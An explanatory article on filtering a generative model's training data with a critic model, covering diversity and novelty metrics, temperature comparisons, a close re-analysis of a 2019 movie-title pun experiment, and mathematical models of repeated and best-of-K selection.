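# Filtering a Generator's Training Data with a Critic Model: Effects on Consistency and Novelty

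## How critic filtering works and how its effects are measured

Critic filtering is a way of preparing training data for a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce text, images or other material. One system produces many candidate outputs, and a second, the critic, scores each one. A fixed rule determines which candidates to keep, and engineers train a generator, called the student, on those. The critic may be a neural network that predicts human ratings, a few hand-written conditions, or a program that runs code and checks the result. Developers have used versions of the method for translation systems, chatbots and coding assistants, largely because scoring an output costs much less than paying a person to write a good one.

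Filtering is meant to improve reliability, since a student trained only on good examples should produce fewer bad outputs. But those examples may also be less varied, which could make the student's outputs more alike or closer to what already exists. *Modelling the Socialization of Creative Agents in a Master-Apprentice Setting* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2019) reported both effects from a single experiment with movie-title puns. Whether the two effects generally occur together depends a good deal on the measure and the basis for comparison.

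### Candidates, critic and selection rule

The oldest version of the procedure is self-training, in which a model supplies its own training data. *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu et al., 2019) describes the classic algorithm. It first trains a base model on a small set of pairs, such as English sentences with their German translations, then uses that model to translate a much larger set of untranslated English sentences. It selects some of the resulting pairs, trains a new model on them together with the original pairs, and repeats the process from the translation step. Each pass is a round. Selection has often relied on the probability the model assigned to its own output, which makes the model its own critic, but the algorithm also allows keeping every pair.

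Besides the student's own outputs, candidates can come from a teacher, usually a larger model or a program built on different principles, or from people's writing, even informal comments under a social-media post. The pun experiment drew on all of these. The source matters because a filter can only select from the candidates it receives. The student's own outputs are limited to what it can already produce, however rarely, but a teacher or a crowd can supply material the student would never produce.

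Two selection rules recur in the literature. A threshold filter keeps every candidate that scores above a fixed mark. Best-of-K selection draws K candidates for one input and keeps the one with the highest score. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat models of that name, describes best-of-K selection. For each prompt, the sample with the highest score from a reward model (a critic trained on human preferences) became the new target for fine-tuning. The gap between the best and median scores indicated the potential gain, and more random sampling produced more varied candidates.

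Threshold filtering and best-of-K selection have different side effects. Suppose a model gives ten answers to an easy question, nine of them acceptable, and ten answers to a hard one, none acceptable. A threshold filter keeps the nine acceptable answers and drops the hard question from the training data. Best-of-K selection keeps one answer to each question, including the least bad answer to the hard one. The threshold therefore protects the quality of each example but can tilt the data towards easy inputs, while best-of-K selection keeps hard inputs in the data but can let in bad examples.

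Neither rule, in its basic form, checks for repetition. A critic that scores candidates one at a time will pass ten copies of a good output as readily as ten different good outputs. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which concerns image generators, defines a general acceptance rule in which a candidate's chance of being accepted rises with its score and its rank in the batch. Best-of-K selection is a special case of this rule. According to the paper, removing duplicates may be necessary to maintain diversity, which adds a criterion that the critic lacks.

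In critic filtering, the critic filters the training data, and the student trained on that data generates text without a critic. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, instead use a critic during generation. They leave the generator unchanged and use the critic at every step to re-weight the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).

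### Consistency

Consistency here means how reliably outputs reach an acceptable quality across different inputs. Quality scores may come from human raters, from automatic checks such as running a program against tests, or from BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts written by people. The source of the scores should be independent of the critic that did the filtering, because a student trained on one critic's selections will tend to score well with that critic, and such a score is weak evidence that the outputs are good.

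The scores can then be summarised by their average, by the share of outputs at or above a threshold, or by their spread across inputs, and these summaries can rank models differently. For example, suppose two models each answer four inputs and are rated from 1 to 5. The steady model receives 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the erratic one receives 5, 5, 1 and 1. Their averages are equal. With a threshold of 3, the steady model always passes and the erratic one passes half the time. With a threshold of 4, the steady model never passes and the erratic one still passes half the time. The steady model has the smaller spread, but a model that received a 1 for everything would have the same spread, so spread means little without the average. When several people rate each output, their ratings should be averaged for each input before the spread is computed, so that disagreement among raters isn't mistaken for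 inconsistency in the model.

### Diversity and novelty

Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. The common measures capture rather different things.

Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of a model's generated sentences, with the generated set itself as the reference (Nadeem, Cho and colleagues, 2020, *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*). High self-BLEU means low diversity, so some papers report 100 minus the score.

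Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is the sum of −p log p over all outputs, where p is the probability of each. A model that gives four outputs equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A count of distinct outputs, given enough samples, would be four in both cases. Counting works best where outputs have a short final form, as in mathematics. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the different answers to each question. For longer texts, the Vendi score estimates an effective number of distinct outputs from their similarity in meaning. For K samples, it ranges from 1, when all are the same, to K, when they have nothing in common.

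Measures of wording and measures of meaning can move in opposite directions, so a study that counts only word sequences can report a gain in diversity even when the outputs have become more alike in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open language model, with a version after several further stages of training. On a story-writing task, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

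Some loss of diversity is also harmless, because wrong answers are often wrong in many different ways and a good filter removes them. To separate this loss from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both among all outputs and among only the correct ones. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the drop remained among correct outputs, compared with 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Where correctness can be checked, diversity among correct outputs is the relevant measure of whether filtering has done harm.

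Researchers must also choose whether to measure diversity for one input or over a whole corpus. Suppose three models each suggest four names for a bakery, four for a barber and four for a bookshop.

| What the model does | Different names for the bakery | Different names among all twelve | New to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives four well-worn puns for each trade ("Flour Power", "Upper Crust") | 4 | 12 | No |
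| Repeats one freshly coined name for each shop | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Offers the same four neutral names to every shop ("Corner House") | 4 | 4 | No |

By either count, the model with the well-worn puns is the most diverse, though it has produced nothing new, and the only novel model, the one with the coined names, is the least diverse. Measured diversity also depends on how outputs are sampled. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) takes one output per input and measures diversity across inputs, and by that measure the model with four neutral names could easily look as varied as the others. Real models can also differ in their diversity within one prompt and across prompts. In *ORPO* (2024), which introduces a method of training on human preferences, a small model trained with that method gave the most similar answers when sampled repeatedly on one prompt, but its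 answers to different prompts were less alike than those of the same model trained with a rival method.

Novelty is the distance between an output and what already exists, so every measure of it needs a reference. Chen and Dolan's *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation* introduced PINC for judging paraphrases. PINC is the share of an output's word sequences that do not occur in a reference text, averaged over sequences of one to four words. If the reference is "the early bird catches the worm" and the output is "the early bird catches the bus", then one of the six single words is new, as are one of the five pairs, one of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences, for an average of about 0.24. To measure how far an output departs from the training data, one can compute PINC against every training example and keep the lowest value, because an output that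 nearly copies any one example is not novel.

A string of random words would score close to 1 on PINC, so the score is hard to interpret without some measure of quality. Chen and Dolan therefore paired it with BLEU to check meaning. PINC also compares output only with its reference texts, so an old joke that is missing from the training data counts as new. To measure novelty in the wider sense, researchers mostly ask people. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar had raters judge whether a pun was obvious and whether it sounded familiar, as a stand-in for H-creativity. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden uses that term for an idea that nobody has had before, and P-creativity for an idea new only to its maker. Such ratings depend on what the raters have come across, and a pun can sound familiar merely because it is well made.

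### The temperature comparison

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature makes its output more reliable and less varied, without a critic or retraining. The model produces text one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Before each draw, the program raises these probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 into 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches one.

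*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows samples from a model of news text at several temperatures. At 2.0 the syntax broke down, at 0.7 the sentences were fluent and varied, and at zero the model returned the same sentence about a company's share price every time. Plotting quality against diversity at many temperatures gives a curve. A change in training is a clear improvement only if it moves the whole curve, or at least the useful part of it, toward higher quality and diversity.

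Without this check, several groups had reported that generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a critic that classifies texts as real or generated, wrote better text than ordinary language models. On a synthetic test where lower scores mean better samples, the best published GAN in the comparison scored 6.91 and the ordinary model 9.40, but the ordinary model scored 5.50 when its temperature was cut to 0.4. Over the full range of temperatures, it gave better quality at equal diversity than the GANs that Caccia and colleagues tested. The later paper *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a GAN that scored slightly better on one measure under the same temperature sweep, though another measure suggested that the ordinary model's samples were more diverse.

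If critic filtering raises a student model's average quality but lowers its diversity, it may have achieved no more than lowering the sampling temperature would have achieved without filtering. The fair test is to lower the temperature of an unfiltered model until its diversity matches that of the filtered student, and then compare their quality. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), who collected over 38,000 paired human ratings, argue in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* for making this comparison at a range of diversity levels, because methods that perform equally well at one level can differ at another.

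There is good reason to think that filtering could do better than adjusting the temperature. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only flatten or sharpen the preferences a model already has. Suppose that the three candidates above are complete answers and that only the one with a 30% probability is correct. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces its probability to 20%. A critic that can recognise the correct answer keeps only that one, and training on it makes the student more likely to produce it. A critic whose scores track the generator's probabilities has no such advantage. Caccia and colleagues list rejection by a likelihood threshold as another way to trade diversity against quality, with only small gains over temperature.

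Lowering the unfiltered model's temperature is a fair comparison. Raising the filtered student's temperature to see whether its diversity returns is a weaker test, because a failure to recover it proves less. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of plausible text that the model can produce. Lowering the temperature can raise precision, but raising it often lowers recall. In most contexts only a few next words are acceptable, while the model gives every word in its vocabulary some small probability, so a higher temperature mostly spreads probability over unacceptable words. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a base model at its best temperature had a 91% chance of solving a programming problem at least once in a hundred attempts, five percentage points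 below a model trained for variety. The base model's correct programs also differed less in structure at that temperature (0.175 against 0.264).

Raising the temperature is also a poor way to increase novelty. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), a score that combines unseen word sequences with quality rose with temperature up to a point that varied by task, then fell. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between temperature and novelty in generated stories, and found that the stories became less coherent as temperature rose.

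Matching two student models on diversity is also complicated. Entropy is the most convenient quantity to match, but two students with equal entropy can still differ in how varied their outputs are to a reader. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) estimates that diversity of meaning responds nearly three times as strongly to entropy per token in fine-tuned models as in base models. A careful study would therefore match on more than one measure.

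Sampling more cautiously can mean lowering the temperature or using another method, such as nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability. Nadeem and colleagues found that the common methods gave much the same trade-off between quality and diversity. Zhang and colleagues found that nucleus sampling did better when diversity was low. They also documented a "likelihood trap", in which the most likely sentences, beyond a certain point, were worse and often repetitive. A model sampled at a temperature near zero is therefore a weak baseline for a filtered student.

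The unfiltered model in the comparison should also be retrained, because retraining has effects of its own. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that ordinary fine-tuning reduces diversity even without a critic. Quality can also rise without one. He et al. gained about 3 BLEU points over three rounds of translation self-training in which they kept every candidate. The best control is a student trained on a random sample of the same candidates, equal in number to those that passed the filter. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) includes such a control for a coding assistant. Of 500 software problems, the model solved 233 before fine-tuning, 231 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples and 239 after fine-tuning on examples chosen by a critic. The critic's selection beat random selection by eight problems,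 a margin that a second training run could plausibly erase.

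## The movie-title pun experiment

The experiment by Hämäläinen and Alnajjar grew out of an earlier system for writing political satire. In December 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it would end its ban on cinemas, and Twitter users responded with film titles that mocked the country's laws, such as "I Know What You Ate Last Ramadan". *A Master-Apprentice Approach to Automatic Creation of Culturally Satirical Movie Titles* (Alnajjar and Hämäläinen, 2018) describes two programs that wrote such titles. The master was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best ones. The apprentice was a sequence-to-sequence model that learned to turn an original title into a satirical one.

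The apprentice trained first on 6,568 of the master's titles and then on 1,483 titles from Twitter. The master's programmers had fixed its standards in code, but the apprentice could learn new ones from people's titles. The master also acted as a critic. Before training, it filtered out human titles that it didn't rate highly enough, and after training, it selected which of the apprentice's outputs to present.

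Forty-eight Arabic-speaking raters judged 50 titles from each program, with 20 ratings per title. They could usually recognise the original film, but they related fewer than half of the titles to Saudi Arabia. They also found most of the jokes familiar and obvious, which Alnajjar and Hämäläinen took as a sign of low H-creativity. The results could not show the effect of filtering, because every title had passed the critic and there was no apprentice without a critic for comparison. The 2019 experiment included that comparison, but with an easier subject.

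### The critic

The new task is to put a food pun into a film title, turning "Beauty and the Beast" into "Beauty and the Beets". The master uses 15,314 nouns for food and drink from the Historical Thesaurus of the Oxford English Dictionary. It starts with 100 copies of a title and replaces a random noun, adjective or verb in each copy with a random word from the list. It then creates 100 more titles by replacing more words and by swapping the endings of pairs of titles. It scores all 200 on four measures and keeps the best 100, repeating the process for ten generations.

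The master uses the same four measures, with a threshold on each, to give a yes-or-no verdict on titles from elsewhere.

| Measure | Aim during the search | Threshold for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in sound between the original word and its replacement | As high as possible | Above zero |
| Similarity in meaning between "food" and the closest word in the title | As high as possible | Above zero |
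| Similarity in meaning between the original word and its replacement | As low as possible, for surprise | Below 0.5 |
| Number of words changed | As low as possible, so that people recognise the film | At most half of the content words |

The score for sound combines rhyme, alliteration, shared vowels and shared consonants, which the program finds in phonetic transcriptions. The scores for meaning come from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it in Wikipedia and news text.

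A title must pass all four thresholds, but they are fairly lenient. Any sound score above zero is enough, so a replacement word may need to sound only slightly like the original. One of the master's titles was "How to Train Your Pepperoni", in which few people would hear "dragon". The thesaurus also lists words only loosely connected to food, such as "steam" and "spit".

Alnajjar and Hämäläinen (2021), in *When a Computer Cracks a Joke*, later used similar measures to generate humorous news headlines and compared the scores with people's judgements. Of the headlines in which people saw a pun, 88% had a positive score for sound. A critic with this threshold should therefore reject few real puns, but the 88% doesn't show how many headlines without a pun also scored above zero.

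None of the four measures concerns novelty. The critic compares a replacement with the word it replaces and with the word "food", but not with other people's jokes, so it can't tell a new pun from an overused one. If filtering made the apprentice less original, it did so as a side effect.

### Four data policies

The training examples included 8,306 titles that the master generated in a single run, as well as titles written by people. For the human titles, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar collected 16,088 comments from an Instagram post inviting people to make up food puns on films. They matched each comment to the nearest film title and kept it if it differed from that title by at most three words and shared at least one word with it. This left 9,294 comments, of which the critic accepted 2,446 (26%).

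The remaining source was the apprentice, an LSTM, which is a type of neural network that processes a sequence one word at a time. It could also copy words from the original title. It trained for 20 rounds of 1,000 steps. After each round, it produced new titles from a list of 1,276 well-known films, and the master then adjusted the training data for the next round.

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar trained four apprentices in this way. They named the four arrangements after psychologist Diana Baumrind's parenting styles, which differ in how demanding and responsive parents are. Plainer names make these data policies easier to follow.

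| Apprentice | Name in the paper | Master's titles | Human titles | Apprentice's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Authoritative | 8,306 | 2,446 that the critic accepted | Those that the critic accepted |
| Unfiltered | Permissive | 8,306 | All 9,294 | All |
| Master-only | Authoritarian | 8,306 | None | None |
| Human-only | Rejecting-neglecting | None | All 9,294 | None |

The paper is slightly ambiguous about whether the unfiltered apprentice saw the master's titles. It describes this apprentice as receiving them, but later groups it with the human-only apprentice, as if neither had seen them. The first reading fits the results better, because only the human-only apprentice wrote titles that closely resembled the human ones. If the unfiltered apprentice had also learned only from people and itself, one would expect its titles to resemble them just as closely.

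### The ratings

For the human evaluation, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar chose 60 film titles at random: 20 with puns only from the master, 20 with puns only from people, and 20 with puns from both. They used each apprentice's output for all 60 films and one of the master's puns for each of the 40 films it had covered, for a total of 280 titles. On the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight, 35 people rated each title on eight statements. That is a large panel for this kind of work, as *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021), a survey of the field, describes three to five raters per output as typical.

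The table gives the percentage of each system's titles with an average rating above 3, the neutral point.

| Statement | Filtered | Unfiltered | Master-only | Human-only | Master itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The title has a pun in it | 93.33 | 66.67 | 78.33 | 86.67 | 92.50 |
| The title is related to food | 60.00 | 33.33 | 31.67 | 60.00 | 37.50 |
| The original title is recognisable | 83.33 | 85.00 | 83.33 | 81.67 | 87.50 |
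| The title is humorous | 56.67 | 43.33 | 31.67 | 66.67 | 62.50 |
| The pun is surprising | 63.33 | 46.67 | 48.33 | 65.00 | 60.00 |
| The pun makes sense in the context of the film | 66.67 | 73.33 | 68.33 | 73.33 | 65.00 |
| The pun is obvious | 90.00 | 68.33 | 70.00 | 75.00 | 80.00 |
| The pun sounds familiar | 70.00 | 71.67 | 68.33 | 78.33 | 67.50 |

The last two statements are the stand-ins for H-creativity, so for them lower is better.

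### Was the filtered apprentice more consistent?

The filtered apprentice was clearly better than the unfiltered one at the basic task. Raters saw a pun in 56 of its 60 titles, against 40 of 60 for the unfiltered apprentice. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar give no significance test, but treating the two sets of titles as independent samples puts the gap at roughly 3.7 standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of films. The gap in humour, 34 titles against 26, is only about 1.5 standard errors and could well be chance.

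Hämäläinen and Alnajjar judged consistency differently, by whether an apprentice's average rating stayed above 3 on each of the first six statements for each of the three groups of films, which gives 18 averages per apprentice. The filtered apprentice exceeded 3 on all 18, the human-only apprentice on 17, the master-only apprentice on 11 and the unfiltered apprentice on 10. Some margins were small, and the filtered apprentice's lowest average was 3.02. The human-only apprentice's one failure, an average of 2.87, was on the statement about food for films that only the master had covered, so it had never seen a pun on any of those films.

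The filtered apprentice's ratings also varied less from one group of films to another. Its average ratings for containing a pun ranged from 3.41 to 3.47, compared with 3.05 to 3.23 for the unfiltered apprentice. The difference was larger for relation to food, where the filtered apprentice's averages ranged from 3.09 to 3.23 and the unfiltered apprentice's from 2.32 to 2.87. The paper's standard deviations are less informative because they appear to pool individual ratings, and so include disagreement among raters. They lie between about 1.0 and 1.4 for every apprentice.

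Several measures support the claim about consistency, at least for the films in the study. Every test film had a pun in at least one of the two original sources, and the apprentices practised on a fixed list of well-known films after every round. The filtered apprentice could therefore produce an acceptable pun on a film, train on that pun, and later produce something similar for the raters. Its performance on films outside the training data is unknown.

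### Was it less original?

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar conclude that filtering made the apprentice "more consistent, but less H-creative". The claim about H-creativity rests on the two statements about novelty, but only one of them supports it. Raters found the pun obvious in 54 of the filtered apprentice's titles and 41 of the unfiltered apprentice's, a gap of about 2.9 standard errors. They found it familiar in nearly the same number of titles, 42 and 43 respectively.

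The averages for each group of films complicate the matter further.

| Films with puns from | Apprentice | Contains a pun | Pun is obvious | Pun sounds familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | Filtered | 3.43 | 3.22 | 3.13 |
| Both sources | Unfiltered | 3.23 | 3.21 | 3.30 |
| People only | Filtered | 3.41 | 3.24 | 3.16 |
| People only | Unfiltered | 3.05 | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| Master only | Filtered | 3.47 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
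| Master only | Unfiltered | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.04 |

For films that both sources covered, the two apprentices scored the same on obviousness, but the filtered apprentice's puns sounded less familiar. The unfiltered apprentice's familiarity average of 3.30 was the highest in the study. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar credit the unfiltered apprentice with the best H-creativity, but this is true only of its averages for the other two groups of films, where it also had the most trouble making puns.

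That may be the main reason for the gap in obviousness. By "The pun in the title is obvious," the researchers meant that anyone could have thought of the pun. Raters could also have taken it to mean that the pun is easy to spot, which would make a high score a compliment. Titles without a clear pun would then score low on obviousness and so count as original.

The ratings fit this second reading fairly well. Across the 14 rows of averages in the full results, one for each system and group of films, containing a pun has a correlation of about 0.89 with being obvious but only about 0.43 with sounding familiar. The counts of titles show a similar pattern. The unfiltered apprentice had 40 titles with a recognised pun and 41 with an "obvious" one, while the filtered apprentice had 56 and 54. The unfiltered apprentice's puns were therefore no less obvious, relative to the number that people noticed.

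One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. Given "The Butterfly Effect", the filtered apprentice wrote "the butterfly chicken", while the unfiltered apprentice returned "the butterfly effect" unchanged. A rater who saw the unchanged title would have little reason to agree that its pun was obvious, so the title would raise the apprentice's H-creativity score despite having no novelty. The paper does not give the number of unchanged titles, but the unfiltered apprentice received the two highest averages of any system for a recognisable original (3.59 and 3.64), which is consistent with frequent copying.

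Familiarity is probably the better of the two measures, and the filter made little difference to it. The familiarity percentages rise with the share of human titles in the training data. They are lowest for the master and the master-only apprentice, which had none, followed by the filtered apprentice, the unfiltered apprentice, and the human-only apprentice at 78.33%. Each apprentice differs from the next by only one title, except at the last step, so the order could be accidental. If it is real, the likely reason is that people on Instagram make puns that others have heard before, so a critic that removes most of their titles would make the apprentice's puns slightly fresher.

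The automatic measures give some support to the idea that the filtered apprentice had a narrower range. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar used BLEU and PINC to compare each output with its nearest match among the master's titles. The master-only apprentice stayed closest to the master, the filtered apprentice was a little further away, and the other two diverged most. This is evidence of imitation, but nobody measured how diverse each apprentice's titles were, so the experiment does not show whether filtering reduced diversity.

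When Hämäläinen and Alnajjar read the titles themselves, they thought the unfiltered and human-only apprentices were the worst of the four. The human-only apprentice turned "The Butterfly Effect" into "the lasagna effect lazarus" and "Under the Skin" into "fryday the 13". Yet the raters gave that apprentice the best marks for humour. In *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods* (2021), the two researchers attributed this contradiction to their questions, which they decided were too abstract and left people room to read more into a title than the program had put there. In their survey of the field from the same year, they question what an average of 3.5 means if every rater has understood the question differently, and they recommend more concrete wording. For the pun "a big missed steak", evaluators would ask raters whether it is funny because "missed steak" sounds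 like "mistake".

Other researchers could use the individual ratings to check whether the "obvious" scores came from titles without a pun, but the public dataset, *Movie Title Puns*, doesn't include them. It has two files, one of popular film titles and one of human-written puns. The ratings may be worth checking because Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, reran a set of human evaluations in language research and found flaws in every one they had selected, including errors in the published numbers.

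### What else differed between the apprentices

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar used two filters for one apprentice, one on the human titles and one on the apprentice's own outputs, and neither for the other apprentice. The ratings therefore cannot show which filter mattered. Separating their effects would take two more apprentices, each with only one of the filters. A control with 2,446 human titles picked at random would also help.

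Filtering the human titles also changed the mix of sources. Andrus and Fulda (2022) describe a master that both generates training data and curates human examples, so each human title it rejects increases the share of its own titles in the data. Excluding the apprentices' own outputs, the master's titles made up 47% of the unfiltered apprentice's data and 77% of the filtered apprentice's. The filtered apprentice would therefore have stayed closer to the master's style even if the critic had chosen human titles at random.

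The human-only apprentice gives the best clue to which filter mattered. It trained on all 9,294 human titles without any critic, yet raters saw a pun in 52 of its 60 titles and found 40 of them humorous, the highest share for any system. The unfiltered human titles were therefore good training data. For films that both sources covered, the human-only apprentice scored slightly higher than the filtered apprentice on containing a pun (3.45 against 3.43), and its lead was larger on relation to food (3.28 against 3.09) and humour (3.28 against 3.08).

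The unfiltered apprentice trained on those titles too, along with the master's titles and everything it had written itself. Its own outputs are the most likely cause of its poor ratings, since the filtered apprentice also trained on the master's titles. The paper describes the master adding the unfiltered apprentice's outputs to the training data after each round. If none were later removed, and the apprentice wrote one title per film, it would have had 24,244 of its own titles by the final round, compared with 17,600 from the master and people combined. Repeatedly training a model on its own unchecked output can degrade it. That could have happened here because each title the apprentice copied unchanged became a training example for copying. The critic would probably have rejected such titles because they contain no replacement word to score.

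On this account, the critic helped mostly by keeping the apprentice's own mistakes out of its training data, and selecting human titles may have contributed little. The experiment can't confirm this account, but the account explains why an apprentice that had no critic and never trained on its own work did nearly as well as the one with a critic.

The results may also depend on chance in training. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar trained each apprentice once, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) for all four to make them comparable. A shared seed gives every model the same starting point, but networks trained on different data soon diverge, and a single run cannot show how much the results would vary with another seed. The standard errors above account only for the choice of films. With several seeds per policy, a gap of 16 titles in 60 might well remain,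 but a gap of four, such as the one between the filtered and human-only apprentices on puns, could easily change sign.

### The Finnish poetry sequel

In a second 2019 paper, *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar applied the master-apprentice method to Finnish verse. They used two masters, one with standards derived from 19th-century poems and one with standards from the 20th century. Each master rewrites stanzas from existing poems, scores the results on sound, meaning, imagery and metaphor, and accepts those that score above zero on all four. One apprentice trained on about 11,900 poems by the 19th-century master, another on about as many by the 20th-century master, and a third on both sets. The masters judged the apprentices' finished poems but did not filter any training data, so the study does not test critic filtering, though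 it is still useful for what it shows about critics and the apprentices that learn from them.

| Apprentice trained on poems by | Accepted by the 19th-century master | Accepted by the 20th-century master |
|---|---|---|
| The 19th-century master | 28% | 33% |
| The 20th-century master | 36% | 39% |
| Both masters | 47% | 51% |

The 19th-century master accepted more poems from the other master's apprentice than from its own, so the apprentices had not learned the taste of a particular century. Both masters accepted the most poems from the apprentice with twice the data, and Hämäläinen and Alnajjar think the amount of data probably explains this. If they are right, training set size can change a critic's acceptance rate by more than ten percentage points. In the pun experiment, the unfiltered apprentice had the larger training set but did worse, so a shortage of data cannot explain its results.

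For this study the two researchers asked people much more concrete questions, such as whether particular words in italics rhymed, and let them answer "I don't know". People chose that answer around 80% of the time for the statements about groups of related words in a poem. On a scale without that option, they would have had to give a number despite being unsure. People mostly agreed with the program on ordinary rhyme, but less often on shared vowels and consonants. For example, the program counted "jo" and "ja" (Finnish for "already" and "and") as sharing consonants, but readers apparently don't notice such a slight resemblance. The pun critic's score for sound also includes shared vowels and consonants, and any positive score passes, so the critic may well have accepted titles in which nobody would hear a pun.

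Ten people also compared ten pairs of poems, each with one version by a master and one by the apprentice that had learned from both masters. They mostly preferred the apprentice's version, and the master's version did not win a majority in any pair. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the pun experiment had a similar result. Raters judged 60% of the filtered apprentice's titles to be related to food, compared with 37.5% of the titles by the master that had taught it and filtered its data. The pun apprentice could have learned this from the human titles, whereas the poetry apprentice had only the masters' poems to learn from.

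## Mathematical models of repeated selection

The pun apprentices trained for 20 rounds, but Hämäläinen and Alnajjar evaluated each only once, so their results can't show how the effects of selection build up. Mathematical models can show this build-up for an idealised student that reproduces its training data perfectly. In these models, the number of candidates a critic rejects matters less than whether it keeps distinguishing between the rest.

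### Filtering as reweighting

Suppose a generator produces an output x with probability p(x), and the critic accepts x with probability a(x). A student that matches the filtered data exactly will produce x with probability

p(x) × a(x) / A

where A is the overall acceptance rate, the sum of p(x) × a(x) over all outputs. Outputs with an above-average chance of acceptance become more common and the rest become rarer. Only the ratios between these chances affect the result. Acceptance rates of 10%, 20% and 40% for three outputs have the same effect as 25%, 50% and 100%, though they use up more candidates. An output with zero probability stays at zero.

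With a threshold filter, a(x) is either 0 or 1. The probability of every accepted output grows by the same factor, 1/A, so accepted outputs keep their relative proportions. From the second round on, the student produces only outputs that the critic accepts, so only the first round narrows the range of outputs.

Graded selection, in which the chance of acceptance rises with the score, keeps changing the proportions of different outputs. For example, three outputs might have starting shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and chances of acceptance in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

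| Round | A (weight 1) | B (weight 2) | C (weight 4) | Average weight | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.3% | 47.1% | 2.76 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.5% | 68.1% | 3.30 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 15.5% | 82.6% | 3.63 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 90.9% | 3.81 | 0.47 |

Entropy rises in the first round because C, the best output, was also the rarest. It then falls every round as C's share approaches 100%. A threshold that rejected only A would instead leave B at 75% and C at 25% after the first round and every later one.

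Filtering can also raise entropy permanently. Suppose a model gives the same bad reply 70% of the time and three good replies 10% of the time each, for an entropy of 1.36 bits. If a critic rejects the bad reply, the three good ones become equally likely and entropy rises to 1.58 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would instead raise the bad reply's share to 94%. Filtering can therefore make a student with one dominant fault both more reliable and more varied.

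### Best-of-K selection

Under best-of-K selection, an output's chance of acceptance depends on the other candidates. If K is 4 in the example above, A wins only when all four draws are A, which happens 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power). C wins whenever it appears, which happens 34% of the time, and B wins the remaining 53%. For an exact student, three rounds of best-of-4 selection have the same effect as one round of best-of-64, and C's share rises to 81% after two rounds and 99.9% after three.

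Researchers usually measure the size of such a change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities. Many papers give the divergence for best-of-K selection as ln K − (K−1)/K. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this is only an upper bound, and that a best-of-K output beats a single ordinary draw at most K/(K+1) of the time.

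| K | Upper bound on divergence | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 adds at most a few percentage points to the win rate but raises the bound on divergence by more than 70%.

The true divergence can be far below the bound. If the generator has two equally likely outputs and one is better, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), however large K is. The bound is close to the true divergence when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the K candidates, as with long texts, but it can overstate the divergence for short answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs such as images.

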